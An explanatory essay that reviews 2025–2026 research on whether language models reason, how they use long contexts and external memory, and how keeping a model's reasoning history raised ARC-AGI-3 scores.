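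In his combative article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost none with eight discs. First-year computer science students write programs that solve these puzzles. Iman Mirzadeh, a co-author of both Apple papers, told Marcus that giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which its human author credits to Claude Opus, replied that the experiment did not separate "reasoning from typing". The models had to write out every move within a limit on output, and the graders marked a correct method with an incomplete list of moves as a failure. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, because under the rules Shojaee and colleagues set, a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across.

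The unsolvable puzzles are a plain mistake, but the output limit explains less than the reply suggests. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a 13-disc solution of 8,191 moves would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit, but an eight-disc solution of 255 moves would take only about 2,550 tokens. Random slips don't explain the failure at eight discs either. A model that gets through 127 moves without error 80% of the time should get through 255 about 64% of the time, and Claude hardly ever did. Perhaps the models stopped listing moves because the solution would be long, which would also explain why they wrote less. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, which also suggests that their trouble was carrying out the method at length, without a program to do the counting, rather than finding it.

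Marcus concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. He answers that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's accuracy, and that people at least have the excuse of poor memory. That is a reasonable thing to want from AGI, but whether models reason at a human level is a different question, and for that question it matters a good deal that many people fail too.

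### What newer models do

All these models are now old, and later ones cope better with most such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 word problems. Irrelevant context still made performance collapse in GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, but not in the two 2025 models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changes of format and wording also had little effect on the stronger models. However, the templates have been public since 2024, so the 2025 models may have trained on these problems.

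Replacing familiar words with invented ones helps test whether a model relies on wording it has seen before. *INDUCTION* (2026) had models find a logical rule behind a set of examples, then replaced every symbol in the problem with nonsense such as "Blorp" and "Wump". Out of 30 problems, GPT-5.2 solved 20 with the original symbols and 22 with the nonsense ones, while Gemini 3 solved 12 and 10. Differences that small are probably noise. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms of the classical syllogism (all A are B, some B are C, and so on). It judged 99.6% of them correctly with ordinary words and 100% with long random strings. A model that relied on familiar phrases should have done worse with the random strings. However, GPT-5 gave a wrong explanation for about a tenth of those correct judgements, so its perfect score overstated how well it had worked through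 the logic.

Familiar facts are harder for models to set aside than familiar words. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models database tables containing false values to test whether they would answer from the table or from facts learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini scored no lower on the false data than on the true data when it only had to look up one cell. It scored 10 points lower when a question required combining tables, and 19 points lower on the hardest questions. This is the same effect Wu found three years earlier, now in a small but recent model. People show a similar effect, called belief bias, when they accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. Still, a 19-point drop is large enough that it should worry anyone relying on a model to analyse surprising data.

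### Questions that people find easy

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 new questions for *Humanity's First Exam* rather than altering well-known tests. They chose questions that would be embarrassing to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each repeating one task with different details. The models answered without tools.

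The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how consistently each model was right. They ran each question six times, calculated the chance that four runs picked at random would all be correct, and multiplied the results for the four questions in a family. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs lowers a model's score for that family from 1 to 1/3. On this measure the top five averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91% right on single tries but scored only 63% on the consistency measure.

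People don't score 100% on these questions either. Four people tried one question from each family, with pen and paper, and got 90.8% right. That score overstates their ability, because Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. Nobody measured whether people are consistent over sixteen answers. Someone with a 90.8% success rate who made mistakes at random would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since they tend to be careless with some questions and reliable on others. Still, the best models are at or above the human level on the only measure available for both.

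The kinds of errors the models make are more informative than their error rate. Kelly and colleagues used a model to classify the errors and attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model gave nearly the same share. Thinking for longer helped with symbols but hardly at all with pictures. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on the pictures and worst on the text. The subcategory they found hardest was logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' failures on the exam are therefore mostly failures of visual perception, which supports the broader missing-parts view, since it counts perception among the missing parts.

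It is less clear than Kelly and colleagues suggest how much of the rest is due to unreliability. They say that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly all of them solve every family at least once. But that requires only one success in sixteen tries spread over four different questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures look more like a few gaps in ability than unreliability. It got 97.8% right on single tries and only 97.9% when allowed four. It failed about eleven questions nearly every time and almost never failed the others. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

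On the shallow-reasoning view, we would expect a model to solve the famous version of a riddle and miss the changed detail, or to accept a false premise. Such errors made up 8% of the model's wrong answers, but fewer than 1% of all its answers, on questions that Kelly and colleagues had picked because some earlier model failed them. The kind of mistake o1-mini made with the kiwis has become rare, though it still happens.

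### What the new proofs add

Elementary questions can't show the limits of a model's reasoning. The best evidence of those limits is the mathematics of 2026, which no model could have copied: the Jacobian counterexample, the zeta function result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and computer-checked progress, made with AI help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

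Even if the models only recombined pieces from their training data, as someone who holds the shallow-reasoning view might argue, that could still be reasoning. Human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques, and if recombination of that quality isn't reasoning, it is hard to say what would be. A stronger objection is that some results need less reasoning than others. A program can search for a counterexample by trial and error, so the Jacobian result alone would prove little. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence because one false step anywhere in its millions of lines would invalidate it, whereas Apple's researchers saw models go wrong before completing 255 moves of a children's puzzle.

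The models had help with these results. Some of the reasoning behind the Riemann proof was presumably Alpöge's. The zeta function result is better evidence of a model's own reasoning, because a non-mathematician asked for it, but the harness did part of the work. In general, a proof checker can also reject every faulty line. The Apple puzzles tested a model without such help.

Exact checking also lowers how often the model has to be right. Suppose it finds the right idea in 1% of attempts. With 500 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, and a checker will pick it out. Without a checker, there are 99 wrong ideas for each right one and no way to tell which is which. In research mathematics a model only has to be right once, whereas a single wrong answer lowers its consistency score on *Humanity's First Exam*. This is how the same generation of models can prove the Riemann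 hypothesis and miscount coffee mugs. Still, guessing would never produce a proof that long, however many attempts were made, so the model must be reasoning well some of the time.

It is still unclear whether the skill carries over to subjects where answers can't be checked exactly. Developers can generate endless mathematics and programming exercises and automatically reward the model for correct answers. They can't do this for history, legal judgement or running a business, so models may have had much less useful practice in those areas. There is some evidence that the skill carries over at an elementary level. *Humanity's First Exam* has 18 families of questions on cause and effect, common sense, implied meaning and similar topics, and three of the models scored 89% for consistency on them, equivalent to full marks on 16 of the 18. But these are easy questions with short, definite answers.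 Kelly and colleagues note that frontier models still often fail to finish multi-step professional jobs, though something other than poor reasoning can cause such failures.

### What the shallow-reasoning view can still claim

The 2023 version of this view, that models match patterns and would fail on anything really new, is no longer tenable. In a more careful version, skeptics accept the proofs but argue that models become very good wherever training is dense, and that their ability extends beyond those areas much less than a person's does. Mitchell argues that you can usually guess what else a person will be good at from one thing they do well, but that you can't do this with a model. Companies fix embarrassing failures once they become famous, which removes the visible failures but not the underlying weakness.

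*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes this case by testing several models from early 2025 on a sliding-tile puzzle and asking for the shortest solution. GPT-4.5 moved the tiles around until they were in place and said the minimum was 30 moves, when it was actually 15 or fewer. When first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found a 15-move solution. It already knew the method but had not used it without that prompt. The essay attributes this to models adapting the most similar standard problem they know, whereas people can form a new understanding of the problem in front of them.

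The essay also says that if later models pass these particular tests, this will be "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, because developers could have trained on them. That concern is fair, but a view that no result can count against is not very useful. The fair test is to keep writing new simple questions and see whether new models keep failing them. *Humanity's First Exam* comes close to this. Its questions were written between May and July 2026 and chosen because models of the time got them wrong, and most of the models tested on them came out later. If ability hardly extended beyond the training data, the newer models should have failed about as often as the older ones. The best of them scored 98%, and the remaining errors are mostly on questions about pictures.

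A February 2026 survey of reasoning failures offers broader support. According to Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, the survey found that models still fail on seemingly simple problems, especially those with several steps, and that rewording a question can change the answer. It attributes these failures to the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The survey covers only models from before its publication, and the proofs came later. Its conclusions are also milder than the headline. Peiyang Song, a co-author, told Live Science that scaling alone was unlikely to fix all the failures, and that language models are "clearly part of the AGI picture".

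Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not an author, went further and told the magazine that step-by-step reasoning is "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". This is true of how the text is produced, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning is good, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever produced it. GPT-5 gave wrong explanations for correct syllogisms, which is a better reason to distrust what models write about their own thinking.

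Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is the hardest part of the view to answer. He called the problem "very fundamental". The tests above don't really address it, because they all examine models that have already been trained. A model could need a thousand times as many examples as a student to learn a subject, yet still reason well about it afterwards. If Sutskever is right, the weakness lies in how models learn, and it will matter most when a job calls for something their training never covered.

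## What can a language model remember without changing its weights?

Sutskever's complaint is about training. Once the weights are fixed, new information can reach a model only through its context window, either put there directly or retrieved from an outside store.

### Looking things up in the context window

A model uses the text in its window through a mechanism called attention. Parts of the network called heads do this, and a large model has thousands of them. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a key, which acts as a label; a value, which holds the content to pass on; and a query, which acts as a search term. To process a new token, the head multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a total that is higher when the query and key match better.

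Suppose a document says near the start that Maria's locker code is 4471 and ends with "Maria's locker code is". An attention head with suitable weights gives the code's tokens a high score, so their values make up most of its output, and the model writes 4471. The software running the model stores the keys and values until the session ends.

The work of reading a text grows faster than its length. The model compares each token with itself and every token before it, so reading n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 8.2 billion for GPT-4o's window of 128,000. A text four times as long, with 512,000 tokens, takes about sixteen times as many comparisons, or 131 billion. The model also compares each new token it writes with everything already in the window, and the stored keys and values take up memory in proportion to the text's length.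 Some newer designs save work by having most layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which can lose detail.

Length can also make the right token harder to pick out. A head turns its scores s₁ to sₙ into shares of attention that add up to 1, with token i getting

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others, it gets 13% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.15% among 100,000. To get half the attention, it must score 6.9 points above the others in the shorter text and 11.5 in the longer one. Models can learn to produce large score gaps, so this is not a hard limit, but the calculation suggests that extra length will hurt most when the match is weak or when many passages look relevant.

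### How well models use a long context

In early tests, a model had to find one sentence placed in a long stretch of unrelated text. RULER, a harder collection of such tasks from 2024, became the standard. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes it as largely saturated for frontier models.

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", avoids giving the model matching words to look for. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with the city. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on an ordinary question-answering task from RULER, in per cent:

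| Task and model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| RULER questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| RULER questions, Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

From the shortest texts to the longest, the models' RULER scores fell by about a tenth and their NoLiMa scores by more than half. Not knowing Dresden's buildings may explain some of the low scores on short texts, but it can't explain the decline. The paper's proposed fix, which uses the question to adjust how the model encodes the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. So the model had some of the knowledge it needed but wasn't applying it.

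These two models are from 2024 and 2025, but *General Decision Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in the larger and newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Both became less accurate as texts grew longer, and they used evidence near the middle of a text least. In *UNREAL* (2026), surrounding the evidence with passages retrieved for their similarity to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than surrounding it with the same number of random passages.

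Language models are worse at combining facts than at finding a single one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about sets of documents and found that accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 points as the sets grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell most on questions that required several documents, where Qwen3 Coder, a large model from 2025, dropped from 93% to 61%.

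The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which compares recall from a long context with state tracking and pattern learning. In state tracking, the model has to work out how things stand after a long series of changes. In pattern learning, it has to predict a new case from many earlier ones, such as a chess player's next move from the record of that player's games. *LEAPS* tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. All five were nearly perfect on recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy, and sometimes worse.

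One of those three was the game of balls under cups, played on 100 tables with five cups and three balls each. The model reads a long list of swaps and then says where the balls on one table are. A person with pen and paper could do this perfectly, given time. If each swap takes about 12 tokens, the longest list has roughly 43,000 swaps, of which about 430 involve the table in question. Copying those out would take about 5,000 tokens, well within the 16,000 extra tokens that Yen and colleagues allowed for thinking. The difficulty is finding every relevant swap, because a model that spots each one 99% of the time has about a 1% chance of finding them all.

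Yen and colleagues told the models not to write programs to solve these tasks, though a few lines of code would be enough and an agent doing real work would normally be allowed to write them. They argue that many real jobs are too loosely structured for code to help. That is true of following a negotiation, for example, but much less true of tracking the state of a software project.

The pattern-learning results are harder to excuse, because more examples should make a pattern clearer. Most models did not benefit from them, and performance eventually declined as the input grew. When predicting a financial series, one open-weight model used the last number in the data as its answer because that had matched in two examples, and it ignored the rest of the input.

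Task complexity, as well as length, can make a long context hard for models to use. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several frontier models did well on its basic long-context tasks, but all of them did much worse when the tasks became more complex.

### Keeping notes outside the model

An external store can hold far more than any context window, but it gives the system more tasks, each of which can fail. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later he says he broke his leg playing basketball, and later still he asks for help planning his commute.

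**Writing.** After each session, a model usually reads the conversation and writes short notes, such as "cycles to work". It can miss facts or get them wrong. For *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) invented 20 users with detailed life histories, fed their conversations to commercial and open-source memory systems, and compared the resulting notes with a list of about 15,000 facts worth keeping. Four of the five systems whose notes they could inspect captured fewer than half of the facts. At least 38% of the content of each system's notes was inaccurate. One user said that a new fascination with parrots had made him reconsider his dislike of them, but the system recorded that he disliked parrots.

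**Indexing.** The system then makes the notes searchable, often by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But a note can be important to a question without resembling it. "Broke a leg playing basketball" can matter a great deal to a question about commuting, though it resembles the question much less than "cycles to work" does.

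When the user asks something, the harness retrieves the closest notes, perhaps 20 of them. Chao and colleagues tested this step in a memory system called LightMem by asking directly whether an old fact still held. The new evidence was among the 20 notes 78% of the time, but it ranked first only 5% of the time, while the old fact ranked first 88% of the time.

When new information arrives, a memory system should update the notes it affects. LightMem compares each new note with the three most similar old ones. In about 60% of cases, these included the outdated fact, but LightMem marked only 3% of those facts as needing an update. In *HaluMem*, all but one system missed more than half of the required updates, often because they had never recorded the original fact.

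Deleting a note does not delete the same fact from a summary already made from it. Deleting too much is also a risk. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory can still be a correct record of the past. For example, a user who no longer cycles to work may want to know which route he used to take.

These errors add up. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions from the stored notes, the best system, MemOS, got 67% right and the worst got 35%. MemOS comes from MemTensor, a company that employs several of the benchmark's creators. Between 15% and 30% of the answers were false statements rather than admissions that the information was missing. When the researchers padded each user's history to a million tokens with irrelevant conversation, the accuracy of Mem0, a popular system, fell from 53% to 28%, mainly because it had recorded far fewer of the facts. A newer model would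 probably give better answers than GPT-4o, but it couldn't retrieve facts that the memory system had failed to record.

### Remembering over many sessions

LongMemEval (2024) is the best-known test of memory across sessions. *RecMem* (2026) describes its standard version, in which a model or memory system receives 30 to 40 past chats, about 115,000 tokens in total, and then answers questions about them. Some questions require facts from several chats, and some require dates. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%. But the whole history now fits in a frontier model's context window, so a system can do well without selecting or organising anything.

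In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the history up to a thousand times longer. They collected records of agents using shopping, forum and office websites, and wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer. The questions cover what a page looks like, what an action changes, how to carry out a task, which problems recur, and which assumptions are false on a given site. The larger version has about 500 records per question, or 115 million tokens. Without the history, the best frontier model they tried got 14% right.

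The memory system chose the evidence, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered from it. Here are the average scores over the two versions of the test:

| Memory system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Best standard search over records and notes | 48.5% |
| Search over separate stores of screens, events and notes | 57.8% |
| Codex, a coding agent, searching the records as files | 69.3% |
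| Codex with instructions and search tools for this job | 72.5% |

Codex, an OpenAI product running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, opened files and searched them as a programmer would, with no special memory design. Increasing the history from 25 million to 115 million tokens lowered its score by only about one point, so the amount of stored text hardly mattered, unlike with attention. But Codex took about three minutes per question, while the standard search took a fraction of a second.

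*STALE* tests whether models notice that a remembered fact is no longer true. In its 400 scenarios, as in the cyclist's, the user never says outright that the old fact has changed. The models had both the old fact and the evidence that it had changed in their context windows, among up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, so no memory system could have lost either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55% overall and GPT-5.4 scored 16%. When asked directly whether the old fact still held, Gemini was right about 80% of the time. When the question assumed the old fact, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", Gemini objected only 22% of the time.

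Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in his boot, and the model should conclude that he has moved, though he could be on holiday. The results for false assumptions are more worrying, because a model that knows a user has broken his leg should at least mention it before planning months of cycling. Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks old notes whenever new evidence arrives. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024, from 9% to 68%, so much of the problem seems fixable in the harness.

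### When remembering is worse than forgetting

An outdated memory can leave an agent worse off than no memory at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, showed this with a simulated agent that had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks. At first the same choices kept working, so notes about past successes helped. Then, without warning, the rules reversed and the old choices failed. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with real data files, and ran another in which a user's preferences changed. These are the success rates while the rules were reversed:

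| What the agent did with its notes | Simulated tools | Real files | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept none | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Kept all of them | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Withdrew notes that new evidence contradicted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

An agent with notes kept returning to the wrong tool because the old note still matched the task perfectly, while an agent without notes had some chance of finding the right one. Replacing old notes with new ones did not help with the tools, and also scored 0.21. The agent recorded only successes, and it rarely had a new one while it followed the old note.

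A memory's value depends on how often it is outdated and how well the agent would do without it. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time when it follows a current note and 5% of the time when it follows an outdated one. If it would be right 30% of the time without notes, they help unless more than 72% of those it uses are outdated. If it would be right 84% of the time without them, perhaps because the user has just said what he wants, they do harm once more than 12% are outdated. In the preference test, even the best memory did no better overall than having none.

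The simulated agents were fixed programs that trusted their notes completely, so 0.21 and 0.31 do not measure how often a language model such as Claude or GPT would be misled. Zhou and colleagues did test a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on lists of facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones. The model got 58% right when its memory store kept everything and 89% right with their method, which kept only current facts. They did not test it without memory. With a much longer history, the model got nothing right with their method and 35% right when the store kept everything.

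*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on checking it, controlling what it may be used for, recovering from errors or discarding it. The rarest ability was rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad memory as well as correcting the memory. If an assistant has already booked a bike service for a man with a broken leg, correcting its memory won't cancel the booking. Ding and colleagues call their collection a map of the field rather than a full census, so it supports only a rough claim about where research has focused.

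### Memory in commercial assistants

The memory features of commercial assistants work in the same basic way. Bronsdon (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* that when ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian, software outside the model has saved that statement and passes it to each new conversation. Anthropic's file-based memory for developers' agents can store plans and records of work as well as facts about a user.

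In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic added what they call dreaming, a background process that reviews an agent's memories between sessions and rewrites them. This addresses the right problem, since duplicates need to be merged and notes that no longer apply need to be withdrawn. But *PACMI* notes that repeated rewriting by a language model can introduce mistakes of its own. Bronsdon, whose newsletter is sponsored by a memory company, thinks most products now save and retrieve information well enough but have trouble keeping it true. Two weeks after he gave his own agent a memory, it reported that a vendor approval was still pending, though he had dealt with it a week earlier.

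### Facts are easier to store than skills

Notes suit information that can be stated in a sentence and stays true for a while: an allergy, a preferred format, a deadline, which parts of a project are finished. The coding agents in *LongMemEval-V2* did best on questions about this kind of information. With the larger history, the most accurate system correctly answered 79% of the questions about fixed features of a website, 61% of those about how to carry out a task, and 45% of those about recurring problems. Better search would not have closed the whole gap, because even when Codex received only the records that contained the answer, it got 99% of the questions about fixed features right but only 52% of those about recurring problems. The questions about recurring problems came with a screenshot, so misreading the image may account for some of the errors.

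A skill is harder to write down. A note can list the steps of a task, but much of what an experienced person knows is judgment about cases that no list covers. The pattern-learning tasks in *LEAPS* come closest to testing this. On these tasks, models often gained little from hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples. Models can also fail to act on a stated preference. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, assistants had a user's stated preference but went back to their defaults.

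A memory system also has to select what to store before any question is asked. The systems in *HaluMem* favoured important facts to some extent. Mem0 captured 43% of all facts, but 65% when the facts were weighted by importance. MemOS captured the most by writing nearly 72,000 notes, almost five for every fact on the list. It also accepted more than half of the false statements that the assistant had made and the user had never confirmed. Codex avoided selecting in advance by keeping the original records and picking out what mattered after it received a question, which took three minutes each time.

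## How much does a reasoning score rise when a model keeps its own history?

Testing a model on the same problems with and without its history would directly measure how much that history affects its reasoning score. The closest thing to this test uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation has run several models through two harnesses that differ in how much history they keep. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with one and 97.5% with the other, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

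### Games without instructions

The series began in 2019 with ARC-AGI-1, the puzzles about inferring a rule from coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet designed it to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24% on it, and the 2026 winner scored 91%. Neither test requires much memory, because the solver can see all the evidence at once.

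*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to work both out move by move. In one game, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and then that the aim is to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

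Of the 135 games, 25 are public and open to anyone, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are for the foundation's contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

Forgetting is unusually harmful in these games. *When the harness decides success* (2026) distinguishes information that an agent can look up again from information that it can't. A player who forgets what a key does has to use up a move pressing it again, whereas a programmer who forgets what is in a file can just reopen it. Memory is therefore probably at its most valuable in ARC-AGI-3, and better memory would add less on jobs where most of the evidence stays available.

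### How the score works

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and used the middle performer's count as the human baseline, h. If an agent completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. An agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops the run at about 50 actions to save money. The 1.15 limits the bonus for beating the baseline. Only actions count, so an agent isn't penalized for thinking longer.

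Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, for a total of 15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Speed on the early levels can't make up for missing the later ones.

Because the formula squares the ratio, a modest loss of efficiency lowers the score a lot. An agent that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%. An agent that matched people on the early levels of most games and then got stuck could get the same score, so the total alone can't distinguish the two.

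A score of 100% does not represent an average person either, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes a figure well below 100% likely.

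### From under 1% to 81% with notes alone

When the games came out in March, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Their successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.18% and 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, as Greg Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

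All these scores come from what the foundation calls its standard harness. At each turn, the model sees the current state of the game and replies with a move. The launch prompt also told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. Published descriptions of this setup vary a little over the year, but the basics seem to have stayed the same, so the improvement since March came mostly from the models.

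To find out why the spring models did so badly, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Most often, the models failed by identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. They sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

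ARC Prize treats these as failures to form and revise a theory of the game. OpenAI looked at similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed much of it on the harness.

### Two settings

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

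OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from move to move and used compaction to summarise a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start over. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each change, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

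The foundation now also tests models with a second harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this "provider adapter" as preserving the model's reasoning state and compacting long conversations. The reasoning state is opaque, meaning that the foundation can hand it back to the model but can't read it. Here are the paired results, with the share of each model's shortfall from 100% that disappeared:

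| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history compacted | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, OpenAI's own test) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Over 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the two headline scores come from different settings for how hard the model thinks. ARC Prize's full results allow a cleaner comparison, with the cost of each run in brackets:

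| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made no real difference with the adapter. This is probably because a model with only its notes has to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move, and thinking harder helps it do that. A model that still has its earlier thoughts can build on them, so medium effort is enough. At medium effort, the adapter added 60 points and cut the cost by more than half.

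GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 once the harness kept its reasoning, so reading the grids can't have been much of an obstacle for it. This is evidence against the argument in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) that perception governs performance on the benchmark. Models do make many mistakes with pictures, though, and perception may have held back weaker models more.

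### Was memory the bottleneck?

A missing history was nearly all that held GPT-6 Astra back, but GPT-5.6 Sol, two months earlier, had other weaknesses too. If Sol had lacked only a record of its own thoughts and moves, restoring that record should have brought its score close to 100%. Its score reached only 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Astra, with its history kept in much the same way, scored 99.9% on harder games, more than 60 points higher.

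The earlier models' failures also seem to have mixed causes. Opus saw both uses of the bucket within six moves, when the record of the game was still short, so a longer record would not have helped. It also remembered its theory about teleporting, but the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5's behaviour fits OpenAI's explanation better. In a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on an explanation. A model that lost its reasoning after every move might well do that. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test and ARC Prize had to use a special run that asked the model to explain itself more.

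ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. The spring models had failed to do this. It probably helped in both harnesses, since a model with a better grasp of a game can also write better notes about it. Better reasoning and better memory are hard to separate here, because a model has to work out what matters before it can write it down.

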